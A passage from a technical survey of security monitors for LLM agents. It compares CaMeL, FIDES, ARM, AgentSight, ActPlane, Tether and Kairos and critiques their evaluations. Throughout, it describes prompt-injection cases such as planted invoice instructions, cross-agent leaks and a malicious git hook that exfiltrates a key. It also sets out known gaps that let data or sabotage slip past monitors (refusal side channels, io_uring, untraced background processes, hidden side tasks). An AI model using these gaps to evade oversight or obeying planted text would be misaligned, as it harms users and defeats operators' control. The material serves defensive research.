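*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The policies on data were switched off, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from untrusted text. A coordinating agent delegated work to specialised agents, each running CaMeL. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the plan was fixed before any data arrived. CaMeL can only follow branches that the planner anticipated, so it cannot add a step when a result turns out to require one, as an ordinary agent can.

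With CaMeL, the average attack success rate on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of this improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

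The attacks that still worked all exploited the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, the user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the database contains a planted instruction. The coordinator's program inserts the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user and also e-mails the data to an outsider. All three agents were running CaMeL correctly, but the text's label was not passed from one agent to the other. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack and lowered completion on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points.

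Turning on the data policies costs much more. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL both ways on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. *SPA* (2026), which describes another system that plans before it reads, reports a similar comparison over AgentDojo as a whole. The table gives completion rates without attacks:

| System | Model | Tasks | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Banking | 67% | 38% |
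| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 71% | 38% |
| SPA | not stated | All | 53% | 29% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | Workspace | 64% | 59% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | Travel | 50% | 41% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | Banking | 65% | 53% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | Slack | 64% | 48% |

The CaMeL figures have margins of error of more than 20 points, and the systems enforce different policies, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The results do suggest that the policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL and SPA completed by nearly half. The policies also had few attacks left to stop. Only 0.4% of attacks on SPA succeeded without the policies and none did with them, while 239 of the 240 attacks scored against CaMeL with GPT-5.2 failed even without them. AgentDojo's attacks mainly try to add actions, which separate planning already blocks, so the benchmark is a poor test of policies that control what data a permitted action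 may carry.

For FIDES, the policies mattered more. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. AgentDojo counted three successes with the policies in place, but Costa and colleagues reviewed these and concluded that none was genuine. AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent attempts a call, even if the monitor blocks it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also reports this fault.

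*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports newer figures for FIDES, with a person deciding whether to allow each call that fails the policy. With o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of tasks with a load of 36.8 human approvals. Prudentia, an extension that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, completed 73.2% with a load of 19.2. These completion rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because they include tasks that were completed only because a person approved a call that failed the policy.

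Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks when it ran on GPT-5.2 with Randori's policies on. Part of the reason is that its planner can endorse data, which means marking a particular untrusted value as trusted in the plan. The planner does this before it reads anything from outside, so a planted instruction can't trigger an endorsement, but a careless endorsement can still let an attacker's value through. Without endorsements, the completion rate fell to 62.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another model.

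They also found two leaks in CaMeL. The first is in its interpreter, which raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs and so has the weakness of the four-line program. In their example, an e-mail goes out exactly when a customer's balance exceeds a threshold, although every variable in the final test is still labeled public. The second is in the loop that reruns a plan after a failure. If the policy blocks an attempt because of a secret, the failure reveals one bit about the secret. The label tracking doesn't cover this loop, so repeated attempts can extract the whole secret one bit at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version inherits the interpreter's weakness but doesn't rerun failed plans.

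### What a refusal reveals

The same thing can happen whenever a monitor tells an agent that it has blocked a call. FIDES and Claude Code both report the refusal to the model so that it can try another approach. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows a planted instruction and tries to read a protected file. The reply is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so the agent can tell an outsider that the file exists. The outgoing message contains nothing from the file, so labels that track the results of successful calls do not cover this leak.

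Chinaei's monitor, ARM, is a proxy between the agent and its tools. It keeps a provenance graph, with nodes for tool calls, the data they returned and individual fields of that data. Edges connect each call to its result, and each result to any later call that uses it. Each item of data has one of five trust levels, and a call gets the lowest level among its ancestors. ARM blocks the call if this level is below a threshold.

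ARM also adds a node for each denied call and draws an edge from it to the next call the agent makes. The edge means the denial may have influenced that call. ARM can't inspect the model's reasoning, so it assumes the denial did influence the call and blocks it.

Chinaei tested ARM on three attacks written by hand, with no language model involved. The attacks were a message based on a denial, an untrusted e-mail that passed through a formatting tool, and a contact record with a trusted name and an untrusted address. ARM blocked each one in under a millisecond. The baseline blocked none, but it checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session. FIDES also carries labels through intermediate tools and can label individual fields, so ARM's main novelty is its treatment of denials.

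The denial test is less convincing than the idea behind it. ARM refused the read because the path matched a list of sensitive names, and it would have done so even if the file did not exist. The refusal therefore reveals the monitor's list but nothing about the file. A refusal leaks a secret only if the decision depends on the secret. In Dongol's example of such a leak, a user approves the exact text of one reply, and a planted instruction makes the agent try to send private data first. The monitor allows this only if the data is identical to the approved reply. Either way, the recipient gets one message with the same text, but someone who can time the agent's steps learns whether the private data matched the reply.

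ARM's rule for denials also needs work. As published, the algorithm records the blocked call as a new denial, which would block the next call, and so on for the rest of the session. If only the original denial counted, a message sent a few calls later would get through. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can block harmless calls and miss delayed leaks, but did not measure how often either happens. The graph also depends on someone telling ARM which earlier results a call used. Someone writing a test by hand can specify this, but with a real model the problem of mixed sources recurs.

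### Violations that depend on meaning

Even a monitor that knows exactly where all data came from can't always tell whether an action violates a policy. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a shop's discount rule, and the agent changes "total >= 100" to "total > 100" in a file that it is allowed to edit. The edit is a repair if the shop promises the discount only on orders above 100, but it breaks a correct program if the promise includes orders of exactly 100. The trace contains the same edit with the same labels in both cases. A monitor could catch the harmful edit by requiring the code to pass a test written from the shop's terms, but the test wouldn't show whether the edit was an honest mistake or sabotage.

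Planted text can also cause harm without an irregular tool call. FIDES's quarantined model might obey an e-mail that tells it to write an empty summary, and the agent would then send that summary to the right person. Although the user gets a bad summary, Costa and colleagues don't count attacks that only alter text as successful, because they neither change the agent's actions nor leak confidential data.

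*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) discusses an agent that has to pay the latest invoice from Bob. The invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, and the agent obeys. Dongol's criterion compares the agent with a reference agent that never obeys planted instructions. The reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice simply named Mallory as the payee, so the criterion accepts the payment. It would reject an additional payment to Mallory, because no invoice could make the reference agent send one. This is a sensible way to isolate the harm that prompt injection adds, but the company may still have paid a fraudster, and detecting that takes outside knowledge, such as a list of the company's suppliers.

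A language model used as a judge could apply some of this knowledge. It can compare an edit with the user's request and the shop's terms, or notice that a summary leaves out most of an e-mail, without a rule written for the case. Chinaei keeps such judges out of ARM because the same attack could also fool them. Dongol models a customer support desk that depends on a language model to check each customer's credential. The desk meets his strictest criterion if and only if no single input passes the check for two different valid credentials. Recorded runs of Tensor Trust, an online prompt injection game, include an input that breaks this condition.

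The damage a mistaken judge can do depends on its powers. If every operation needs the approval of both the fixed rules and the judge, the judge can't permit anything that the rules forbid. Its errors are then limited to blocking legitimate work and missing sabotage, though its refusals may also reveal information. For sabotage, the operator has only a measured error rate, with no guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

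A judge that can waive a rule weakens the guarantee that rule provides. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on this damage for endorsements, which can change integrity labels but not confidentiality labels. A judge that can only endorse data could be tricked into endorsing the wrong account number for a payment, but it could not make the monitor treat a secret as public.

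## Tracing system calls to infer what a command did

To label the output of a shell command, a monitor has to identify which files the command read, and FIDES may have to treat the command as having read every file its account can open. Tracing system calls can narrow this down, because any program normally has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or contact a host.

### How a collector records system calls

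A system call consists of an operation and its arguments. When report.py opens sales.csv, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file, and later calls use this number instead of the file's name. Network connections work the same way. In simplified form, version A of the script might produce this trace:

```
open("sales.csv")          returns 3
read(3)                    returns 5210 bytes
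socket()                   returns 4
connect(4, approved host)  succeeds
send(4)                    sends 640 bytes
```

The trace doesn't state which file the "read" call refers to, so the collector has to remember that descriptor 3 means sales.csv.

One way to collect such traces is strace, a standard Linux debugging tool. It pauses the program at the start and end of every system call and records the details of the call. The program needs no changes, but the pauses slow it down.

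eBPF reduces this cost by running part of the collector inside the kernel. The operator loads a small program and attaches it to a hook, which is a point in the kernel's code such as the start of a new process. The kernel then runs the small program each time it reaches that point. The small program can keep notes between events and send records to ordinary software through a buffer. Before loading it, the kernel checks that it will finish and will use memory correctly. As Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, point out, these checks restrict the monitoring program but don't make the arrangement secure by themselves. The operator still has to trust the kernel, the checks and the software that loads the program.

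### Lessons from an earlier monitor

Security researchers built system-call monitors long before AI agents existed. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) describes the mistakes he and his colleagues made with Janus, a sandbox for untrusted programs. When a program tried to open a file, a kernel module paused the program and sent the details to a separate process. That process checked the request against a policy, and the kernel then either continued the call or returned an error, based on the process's decision.

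Several of the mistakes came from keeping a second copy of information that the kernel already had. Janus recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it, and later relied on that record. But the designers overlooked a system call that can make a descriptor refer to a different connection, so Janus could approve a connection that the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code, and nobody found the error until a rewrite several years later. The solution was to get the current type from the kernel.

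Timing caused other problems. A file path is text in the program's memory, and the kernel reads it again after the monitor has approved it. If another thread changes the text in between, the kernel opens a file that the monitor never checked. Janus prevented this by copying the path into the kernel's memory before the check. Links in the file system were harder to handle, because the same path can lead to a different file a moment later. Garfinkel shows that three plausible restrictions on links each leave a gap.

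Another gap was work that a program passes to a running service, such as one that looks up account details.

Refusing a system call can also do harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and drop them before doing anything risky, but never check whether the call to drop them succeeded. If the monitor refuses that call, the program keeps running with administrator rights.

A tool that only records system calls can make many of the same errors. Garfinkel notes that it is worse off in one respect, because it has to interpret whatever the program does, whereas a sandbox can refuse calls that are hard to interpret.

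### Observing agents from the kernel

A list of system calls doesn't explain why an agent ran a command. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds this information by joining eBPF's record of processes, files and connections from the kernel with the conversation between the harness and the model. That conversation is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library's functions, where the text is still readable.

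AgentSight uses three kinds of evidence to connect a model's response with later system calls:

- Descent: it follows every process the agent starts, and every process those start in turn.
- Time: it looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response.
- Content: it looks for file names, commands or addresses that appear in both the response and a call's arguments.

A second language model then reads the combined trace and describes anything suspicious. In the report example, process descent would link the files the script opened to the agent, even though the model's response contains only the name report.py.

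In one case study, a coding agent followed a planted instruction and sent the machine's account file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. The other two case studies involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that delayed one another. Zheng and colleagues report no detection rate or false-positive rate, so the cases show only that the method can work. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks, each run three times, by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. It doesn't block anything, and in the attack it recorded, the file had already left the machine.

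Agent-Warden deals with the narrower problem of following an agent's influence through files. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark on by four rules. A new process inherits its parent's mark, a marked process marks any file it writes, a marked file marks any process that reads it, and a marked process marks its parent when it ends. The last rule deliberately overstates the agent's influence, because the parent may never use the child's output.

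In Cui and colleagues' test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate program, which the agent hadn't started, later read the file. Langfuse, a widely used tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, had no record of the link between the script and that program. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the link in all 30 of its runs on each of two processor types. The researchers designed the scenario to exercise the four rules, so the result shows that the software works as designed but doesn't measure its accuracy in ordinary work. The overhead was 0.2% to 3.5% under a burst of process and file operations.

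Agent-Warden tracks only processes and regular files, so it wouldn't record the upload in the report example. It also keeps a file's mark in memory, so the mark can be lost if memory runs short or the machine restarts.

### Enforcing rules in the kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses eBPF to enforce rules as well as to observe. A rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the process afterwards, or just notify the agent. Rules can also depend on earlier events. One, for example, kills an attempt to commit code unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. A commit inside a script triggers the same rule as a commit in a tool call.

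To find out which instructions such a system could enforce, the researchers collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects. They classified 45% as depending on operations that ActPlane can check in the kernel. Another 38% required reading file contents, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or style, which leave no trace in the operating system.

They then wrote a test around 38 rules, with two compliant runs and three violating runs for each. The violations occurred directly in a tool call, in a script, or behind a command that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violating runs. Three systems that work at the tool call, including FIDES, detected 34% to 40% and caught almost none of the violations behind harmless-looking commands. These results are direct evidence for moving the collector down to the operating system.

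Most of the errors came from the rules, which a language model had translated from ordinary language. ActPlane wrongly flagged 18 of 76 compliant runs, 17 of them because the translated rules were too broad. When the researchers gave the model the cases it had missed and let it revise the rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure was measured on the same cases the model used for the revision, so it may not hold for new ones.

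The false-positive count reflects how the agent reacted to explanations as well as what the kernel matched, since the same kernel engine produced only one false positive when it gave no explanation. Explanations still helped overall. The agent corrected itself after 97.7% of detections with an explanation, compared with 31.4% without one.

In a second test, on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, an unguarded agent did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 misses were harmful messages or file contents. Others were uploads or database changes inside a separate service, where ActPlane had a suitable rule but no hook. ActPlane added 1.9% overhead to a replayed agent session with 32 rules and at most 8.4% to a demanding software build with 100 rules.

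Zheng and colleagues leave ActPlane's compiler out of the trusted computing base, arguing that its bugs could weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems to understate the risk, because the operator's rules also pass through a compiler before the kernel enforces them, and a mistranslated rule would break the operator's guarantee.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader design that would tie each tool's declared permissions to the system calls of its processes, so that a child process could not exceed the permissions of the tool that started it. The paper also explains that this isn't enough on its own, because an agent that writes text from a poisoned memory entry to a file makes the same system calls as it would for any legitimate write.

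### How Tether processes a command

ActPlane checks operations as they happen on the real machine. Tether, which Sistla, Solko-Breslin and others at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities developed, first runs the whole command on a disposable copy of the file system. Sistla and colleagues describe a process with six steps:

1. Tether places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the existing files, but anything it changes goes into the layer.
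2. It runs the command under strace and keeps a list of the files that each process has read. The list passes to any process that receives the first one's output.
3. When the command tries to contact a host, a local proxy holds the request and records its destination and, where possible, its contents.
4. Tether translates the trace so far into abstract actions, of which there are 11, including read, copy, delete and upload. If a process has read one file and then writes another, Tether infers a copy. If it has read several, Tether infers a combination of all of them. If it sends a request after reading files, Tether infers an upload of each file.
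5. The policy checker goes through the actions in order. It keeps a label for each file and host, a label for the agent's context, and a note of whether the agent has administrator rights. It decides each action from these, then updates them if the action is allowed.
6. If the policy allows every action so far, the proxy forwards the held request and the command continues. When the command ends, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. If the policy denies an action, Tether discards the layer and any requests it is still holding.

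Tether can't undo a request that the proxy has already forwarded. Suppose a script uploads a permitted summary and then tries to change a protected file. Tether can discard the change, but the receiving host already has the summary. The command is then only partly undone, though the policy still holds because the upload was permitted when it left.

In the report example, Tether would allow version A and block the other three. Version C complies, but Tether would still infer that it uploads keys.env, because the script opens that file before it sends anything.

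Tether also treats anything a command prints as possibly containing data from any file the command has read, and the harness passes this output to the model. A script that opens keys.env and prints "done" therefore counts as having shown the keys to the agent. Under a policy that keeps secrets out of the agent's context, Tether would block version C even if the script uploaded nothing.

### The same upload twice

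Sistla and colleagues illustrate the labels with three commands. In their example, a company keeps a sensitive inventory in servers.csv. The agent may read it and upload harmless status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the machine. At the start, report.txt is public.

| Command | Inferred action | Label of report.txt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload report.txt | upload from report.txt to GitHub | public | allow |
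| Copy servers.csv over report.txt | copy from servers.csv to report.txt | changes from public to sensitive | allow |
| Upload report.txt | upload from report.txt to GitHub | sensitive | deny |

The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that checks one command at a time must give them the same verdict. Tether gives them different verdicts because the copy changed the file's label. The result would have been the same if the agent had copied the inventory through several temporary files, since each copy passes the label along. The agent can still upload a different file that it copied from a public template.

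A checker that keeps only a log of past events can also catch the second upload, but its rules have to describe each possible chain of copies. Sistla and colleagues make this argument about Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules over a log of tool calls. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns is:

```
m + m² + ... + mᵏ
```

Covering three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies takes 120 patterns, and a chain of five would still go undetected. A single broad rule could instead block the upload of anything written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block the file copied from the public template.

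### The evaluation

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded agent runs, or trajectories, from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system administration tasks, and LinuxArena has software engineering tasks in simulated production systems. The agent does only its assigned task in harmless trajectories and also pursues a hidden side task in harmful ones.

An experiment compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that reviews commands before they run. It used an open-source implementation of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with the default rules and once with Tether's policy added to the classifier's instructions.

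| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful trajectories blocked | Harmless trajectories blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
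| | Auto mode with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto mode with policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether blocked every harmful trajectory in the test, which neither version of auto mode did. But auto mode with the policy blocked less harmless work overall, and on LinuxArena its false-positive rate was about a third of Tether's. Giving auto mode the policy reduced its false positives but also its recall, the share of harmful trajectories it blocked, because it applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently. Neither version of auto mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

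The test covered only trajectories that Tether can handle. Every action had to run in the foreground, where strace could record it, and had to correspond to one of Tether's abstract actions. The comparison therefore leaves out the attacks on which a language model has an advantage over Tether, which are those that depend on the meaning of text or code, such as sabotage in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

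Tether's policy also had an advantage because the researchers developed it by repeatedly running drafts on benchmark traces and having a language model improve the rules. They sensibly set each task's labels and permitted hosts from the description of the main task, without using the hidden side task. But they don't report results on traces that weren't used to refine the shared rules, so both error rates may be higher on new work.

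The 344 harmful trajectories aren't independent samples either, because they come from at most 85 side tasks, and attempts at the same side task may resemble each other. If they were independent, a result with no misses would put the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.9%.

All the trajectories were replays. The researchers rebuilt each environment, imitated its outside services as well as they could, and reran the agent's recorded commands. They excluded any trajectory they couldn't replay to the end. A recorded agent can't react to a block, so the test doesn't show whether a live agent would find another way to do harm, or whether it would recover after Tether wrongly stopped its work.

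The researchers counted a trajectory as allowed if Tether ran out of time on it, which would worsen Tether's results on harmful trajectories and improve them on harmless ones. The rule made little difference here because only one harmful trajectory timed out, after Tether had already blocked it, and excluding the harmless trajectories that timed out or had no score barely changed the false-positive rate. A live monitor that allowed slow commands would be easier to evade, so an operator would probably have to block them and accept the extra false positives.

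### Why Tether blocked harmless work

In 50 of the 74 false positives, the agent edited a protected system file without being asked to, often because it was installing software. In another seven, it contacted a host that the task didn't mention. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials correct under the policy and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. That is reasonable, but it would still interrupt the user.

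The remaining 17 show the limits of the trace itself. The command "grep -r" searches every file in a folder for some text, so it opens and reads all of them. If one of the files is secret, Tether treats the output as possibly containing part of it. The output may be a single line from a public file, but the system calls don't show which file the line came from. To avoid this mistake, the monitor would need to examine the output or account for how grep works. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls.

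### Work that the trace does not follow

Tether stops tracing a command when its foreground part ends. If the command has started a process that is still running, Tether pauses that process and then either resumes or terminates it, depending on the policy. Once resumed, the process runs untraced. The policy can also block such processes altogether.

Databases are difficult because the trace shows only a connection to the database service, not which records the service reads or changes. A label for the whole database would be very coarse, and Tether has no labels for individual tables or rows.

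Sistla and colleagues also analysed trajectories outside the main test, using a stricter policy that forbids background processes and all contact with databases. Under this policy, Tether could intercept another 36.3% of trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. They classified a further 28.2% and 22.1%, respectively, as requiring a monitor to inspect content, which no monitor of this kind can do.

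It isn't clear what these are percentages of. The paper gives no counts, and its wording could mean either all the trajectories that the researchers could replay or only those outside the main test. The two categories add up to 64.5% for one benchmark and 93.6% for the other. If the percentages are of all replayable trajectories, the main test would cover the remaining 35.5% and 6.4%, and the perfect recall would apply to only a small part of LinuxArena. If they are of only the trajectories outside the main test, the paper doesn't explain the rest.

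The paper also gives no false-positive rate for the stricter policy. Many ordinary programming tasks involve a database or a background server, so forbidding both could block a lot of legitimate work.

Some ways of moving data avoid the usual system calls. With io_uring, a Linux feature for fast input and output, a program puts its requests in memory it shares with the kernel, so reads and writes don't have to appear as separate calls. Two processes can also exchange data through shared memory. Agent-Warden doesn't record io_uring operations. Tether refuses access to both mechanisms, which preserves the guarantee but means that programs that need them won't work.

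Encrypted web traffic is another gap. Tether's proxy currently decrypts only traffic to the imitation services in the experiments. For other hosts, it would have the destination but not the contents, unless the operator added a proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic. Tether is also slow because it uses strace. Sistla and colleagues report that this delayed their experiments but give no overhead figure, so Tether's speed can't be compared with that of the eBPF systems. They suggest replacing strace with eBPF.

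### How many blocks would be correct

A false-positive rate of 4.7% sounds low, but its effect depends on how often agents actually violate the policy. Suppose that one run in 10,000 does, and that Tether performs as well as it did in the test. Out of 10,000 runs:

```
correct blocks:  1 × 100%      = 1
false blocks:    9,999 × 4.7%  ≈ 470
```

Only about 1 block in 470 would be correct, and Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that most blocks in real use would stop harmless work. Security researchers call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. The same calculation gives about 1 correct block in 390 for auto mode with the policy, and about 1 in 1,060 for auto mode with its default rules.

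The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on the assumed rate of violations. If one run in 100 violated the policy, 10,000 runs would produce 100 correct blocks and about 465 false ones, so more than one block in six would be correct. An operator whose agents regularly read hostile web pages might be closer to this case than to the first.

If one run in 10,000 contained a violation, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the blocks to be correct. This test was too small to establish a rate that low. Even if Tether had blocked none of the 1,590 harmless trajectories, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate would be about 0.2%.

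False blocks may be tolerable if the agent can easily finish the task another way. They are more harmful if each one goes to a person for approval, because someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests in a row may well approve a harmful one too.

### What the proofs cover

Besides proving that secret data never enters the agent's context, Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove facts about the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. For the particular policy in the experiments, they also proved that secret data can go only to local hosts and that the agent can't gain administrator rights once it has read sensitive or untrusted data.

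These proofs are about abstract actions, so their guarantees apply to the real machine only if Tether infers the right actions from the system calls. If it misses the copy of servers.csv, for example, report.txt keeps its public label and the checker allows the second upload.

Tether uses ordinary software to translate system calls into actions, and the translation is difficult. Linux has many ways to copy a file, for example, and Tether has to recognise each of them. It also has to track which file each descriptor refers to, the kind of bookkeeping that went wrong in Janus. To keep the number of actions manageable, it ignores some files that every program reads at startup and treats groups of unmodified system files as one. These exceptions are further assumptions that the proofs don't check.

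The researchers therefore tested the translation in two other ways. In the first, they generated random sequences of file operations with known correct labels and turned each into a shell script that used randomly chosen copying methods. They ran the scripts and compared Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones.

For the other, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get around Tether. Each of its ten tasks involved sending out a sensitive file or changing a protected one. Against the earliest version, 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because Tether didn't handle hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded.

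Another language model discarded any of the attacker's actions that fell outside Tether's scope, and the researchers tested the repaired versions on the same ten tasks that had exposed the earlier faults. The result is good evidence that they fixed those faults, but weaker evidence that no others remain. Tether's guarantee still depends on its trusted computing base, which includes the translation code, the kernel, strace, the temporary file layer and the proxy.

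## Monitors at the edge of an isolated machine

Tether has to infer what each process did from its system calls. A monitor can avoid this inference by treating the agent, its tools and every script they start as one closed unit, and checking only what enters or leaves. A file write then reaches the monitor in the same form whether it came from a tool call, a shell command or a script that another script started.

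The isolated machine has to contain the agent itself, not just the commands it runs. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a paper on confining compromised coding agents, tested several defences against 74 attacks. A sandbox around the agent's commands stopped only 18. It confined the programs that the agent started but not the agent's other actions, let those programs read any file, and did not protect the contents of the project folder. Isolating the whole machine closes the first gap. The other two need a policy on which files the machine contains and who may change them, wherever the monitor sits.

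### How Kairos isolates an agent

Kairos runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The monitor runs outside it on the host, the real machine. The agent needs no changes, so this also works for closed-source products. Three channels connect the microVM to the outside:

- The file channel carries operations on the working directory, the folder that holds the user's project. A process on the host carries out each operation.
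- The network channel leads to a proxy on the host, and a firewall rule sends all outgoing traffic there. The proxy can decrypt web traffic because the microVM's programs accept its certificates.
- The control channel is the agent's terminal. The user's task arrives through it and the answer returns through it.

The rest of the microVM's file system, including installed tools and temporary files, counts as part of the agent, and the monitor does not check operations there.

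Each crossing becomes an event with five parts:

```
e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)
```

Here *ch* is the channel, *dir* the direction (in or out), *op* the operation, *obj* the file, host or user at the other end, and *v* the content. In the report example, version A's upload would look roughly like this:

```
(net, out, POST, reports.example.com, the summary)
```

The event doesn't identify a tool or process. A script therefore can't evade the monitor by acting outside the tool interface, but the monitor also has less information for determining an event's purpose.

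### Release, refuse or defer

Kairos checks each outgoing effect against the whole trace up to that point. It is an edit automaton because it can release the effect, refuse it and inform the agent, or defer it. It holds a deferred effect while the agent continues, and releases or refuses it later.

Kairos holds different effects in different ways. File writes and deletions go into a temporary layer, much like Tether's, so the agent's machine works with the changed files while the real folder stays unchanged. If a request would change something on a server, the proxy can hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply, such as a report of success. A stand-in doesn't work for a request that fetches a page, because the agent needs the real page, so Kairos has to decide whether to allow those requests before it sends them.

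After Kairos defers an effect, the agent's later work may depend on a file or reply that never comes to exist. Kairos therefore groups the deferred effect with those that follow and decides on them together. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time, and it must decide on that group when another effect needs to be deferred or when the task ends.

If Kairos refuses a held effect, it discards the staged files, but it can't remove a false report of success from the model's context. Rolling back the agent would require access to its internals, so Kairos instead sends a notice that lists what it withheld and tells the agent to continue the rest of the task.

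### The commit hook

A pre-commit hook is a script that the version control system Git runs automatically before saving a set of changes. Many projects use one to check formatting. In the example from *Kairos*, Alice's agent is setting up a repository and reads a guide in which an attacker, Eve, tells it to install a hook.

1. The agent writes the hook into the repository. The text came from an untrusted page, so the policy can't vouch for it, but a rule against all such writes would also block ordinary setup work. Kairos defers the write and keeps the hook in the temporary layer.
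2. The agent goes on working and commits its changes. Git finds the hook in the layer and runs it inside the microVM.
3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve. The request reaches the proxy, and the policy refuses it.
4. A separate decision-maker, called the decision oracle, now has both the hook and the attempted theft as evidence. It refuses the held write, and the hook never reaches Alice's real folder.

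A monitor that had to decide at the first step would have had only the script and its origin to base that decision on. At the second step, a collector at the tool call would have recorded an ordinary commit.

The outright refusal at step 3 requires an explicit rule against sending the key. Without one, the paper's decision procedure would pass the request to the oracle. The example also depends on the hook acting during the session. If the hook did nothing until Alice made a commit on her own machine a week later, the agent's session would contain no evidence of theft, and the oracle would again have only the script's text to judge.

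### Confinement and authorization

*Kairos* makes two claims, and the much stronger one is confinement. Every effect that leaves the machine passes through the monitor, none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor refused. This holds for any agent, including a fully adversarial one, and for any oracle, provided that the three channels are the only ones and that the host and the monitor work correctly.

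The connection to the model's provider is an exception. Most frontier models run on their provider's computers, so the agent has to send its context there, including any files it has read. Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but always releases it, on the assumption that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Tools that the provider runs itself, such as web search, would act without crossing the monitored edge. An operator can avoid the exception by running the model inside the microVM.

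*Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in restricted environments, makes a similar exception. Its proxy allows traffic to a fixed list of 205 domains and to the agent vendor's endpoint. Before each agent starts, probes attempt forbidden operations, try to bypass the restrictions and confirm that permitted operations still work. Kairos's operators could use the same method to look for a forgotten channel, although passing the probes wouldn't prove that none exists.

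Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely, is also assumed here. The trusted computing base includes the host, the virtual machine software and the proxy, which together contain far more code than anyone could examine in full. A flaw in any of it might let an agent escape.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce this reliance on the host. The paper cites cases in which agents escaped containers and virtual machines. Its design gives the monitor its own virtual machine, separate from the agent's. The processor and its firmware protect each machine's private memory from the other machine and from the host's operating system. The only usable disk and network devices in the agent's machine are two virtual ones served by the monitor's machine, so even an agent that takes over its own kernel has to send every file and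 network request through the monitor.

On a development board that approximates the intended Arm hardware, Airlock's protection slowed file operations and short network messages by less than 15%, but cut network throughput by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues still assume that the hardware, the firmware and everything in the monitor's machine, including its kernel, can be trusted, but they don't rely on the host to enforce the policy.

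Authorization, the other claim in *Kairos*, is about releasing the right effects. The operator's policy names the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the parties that may receive it. For each effect, Kairos goes through three questions:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, Kairos refuses it.
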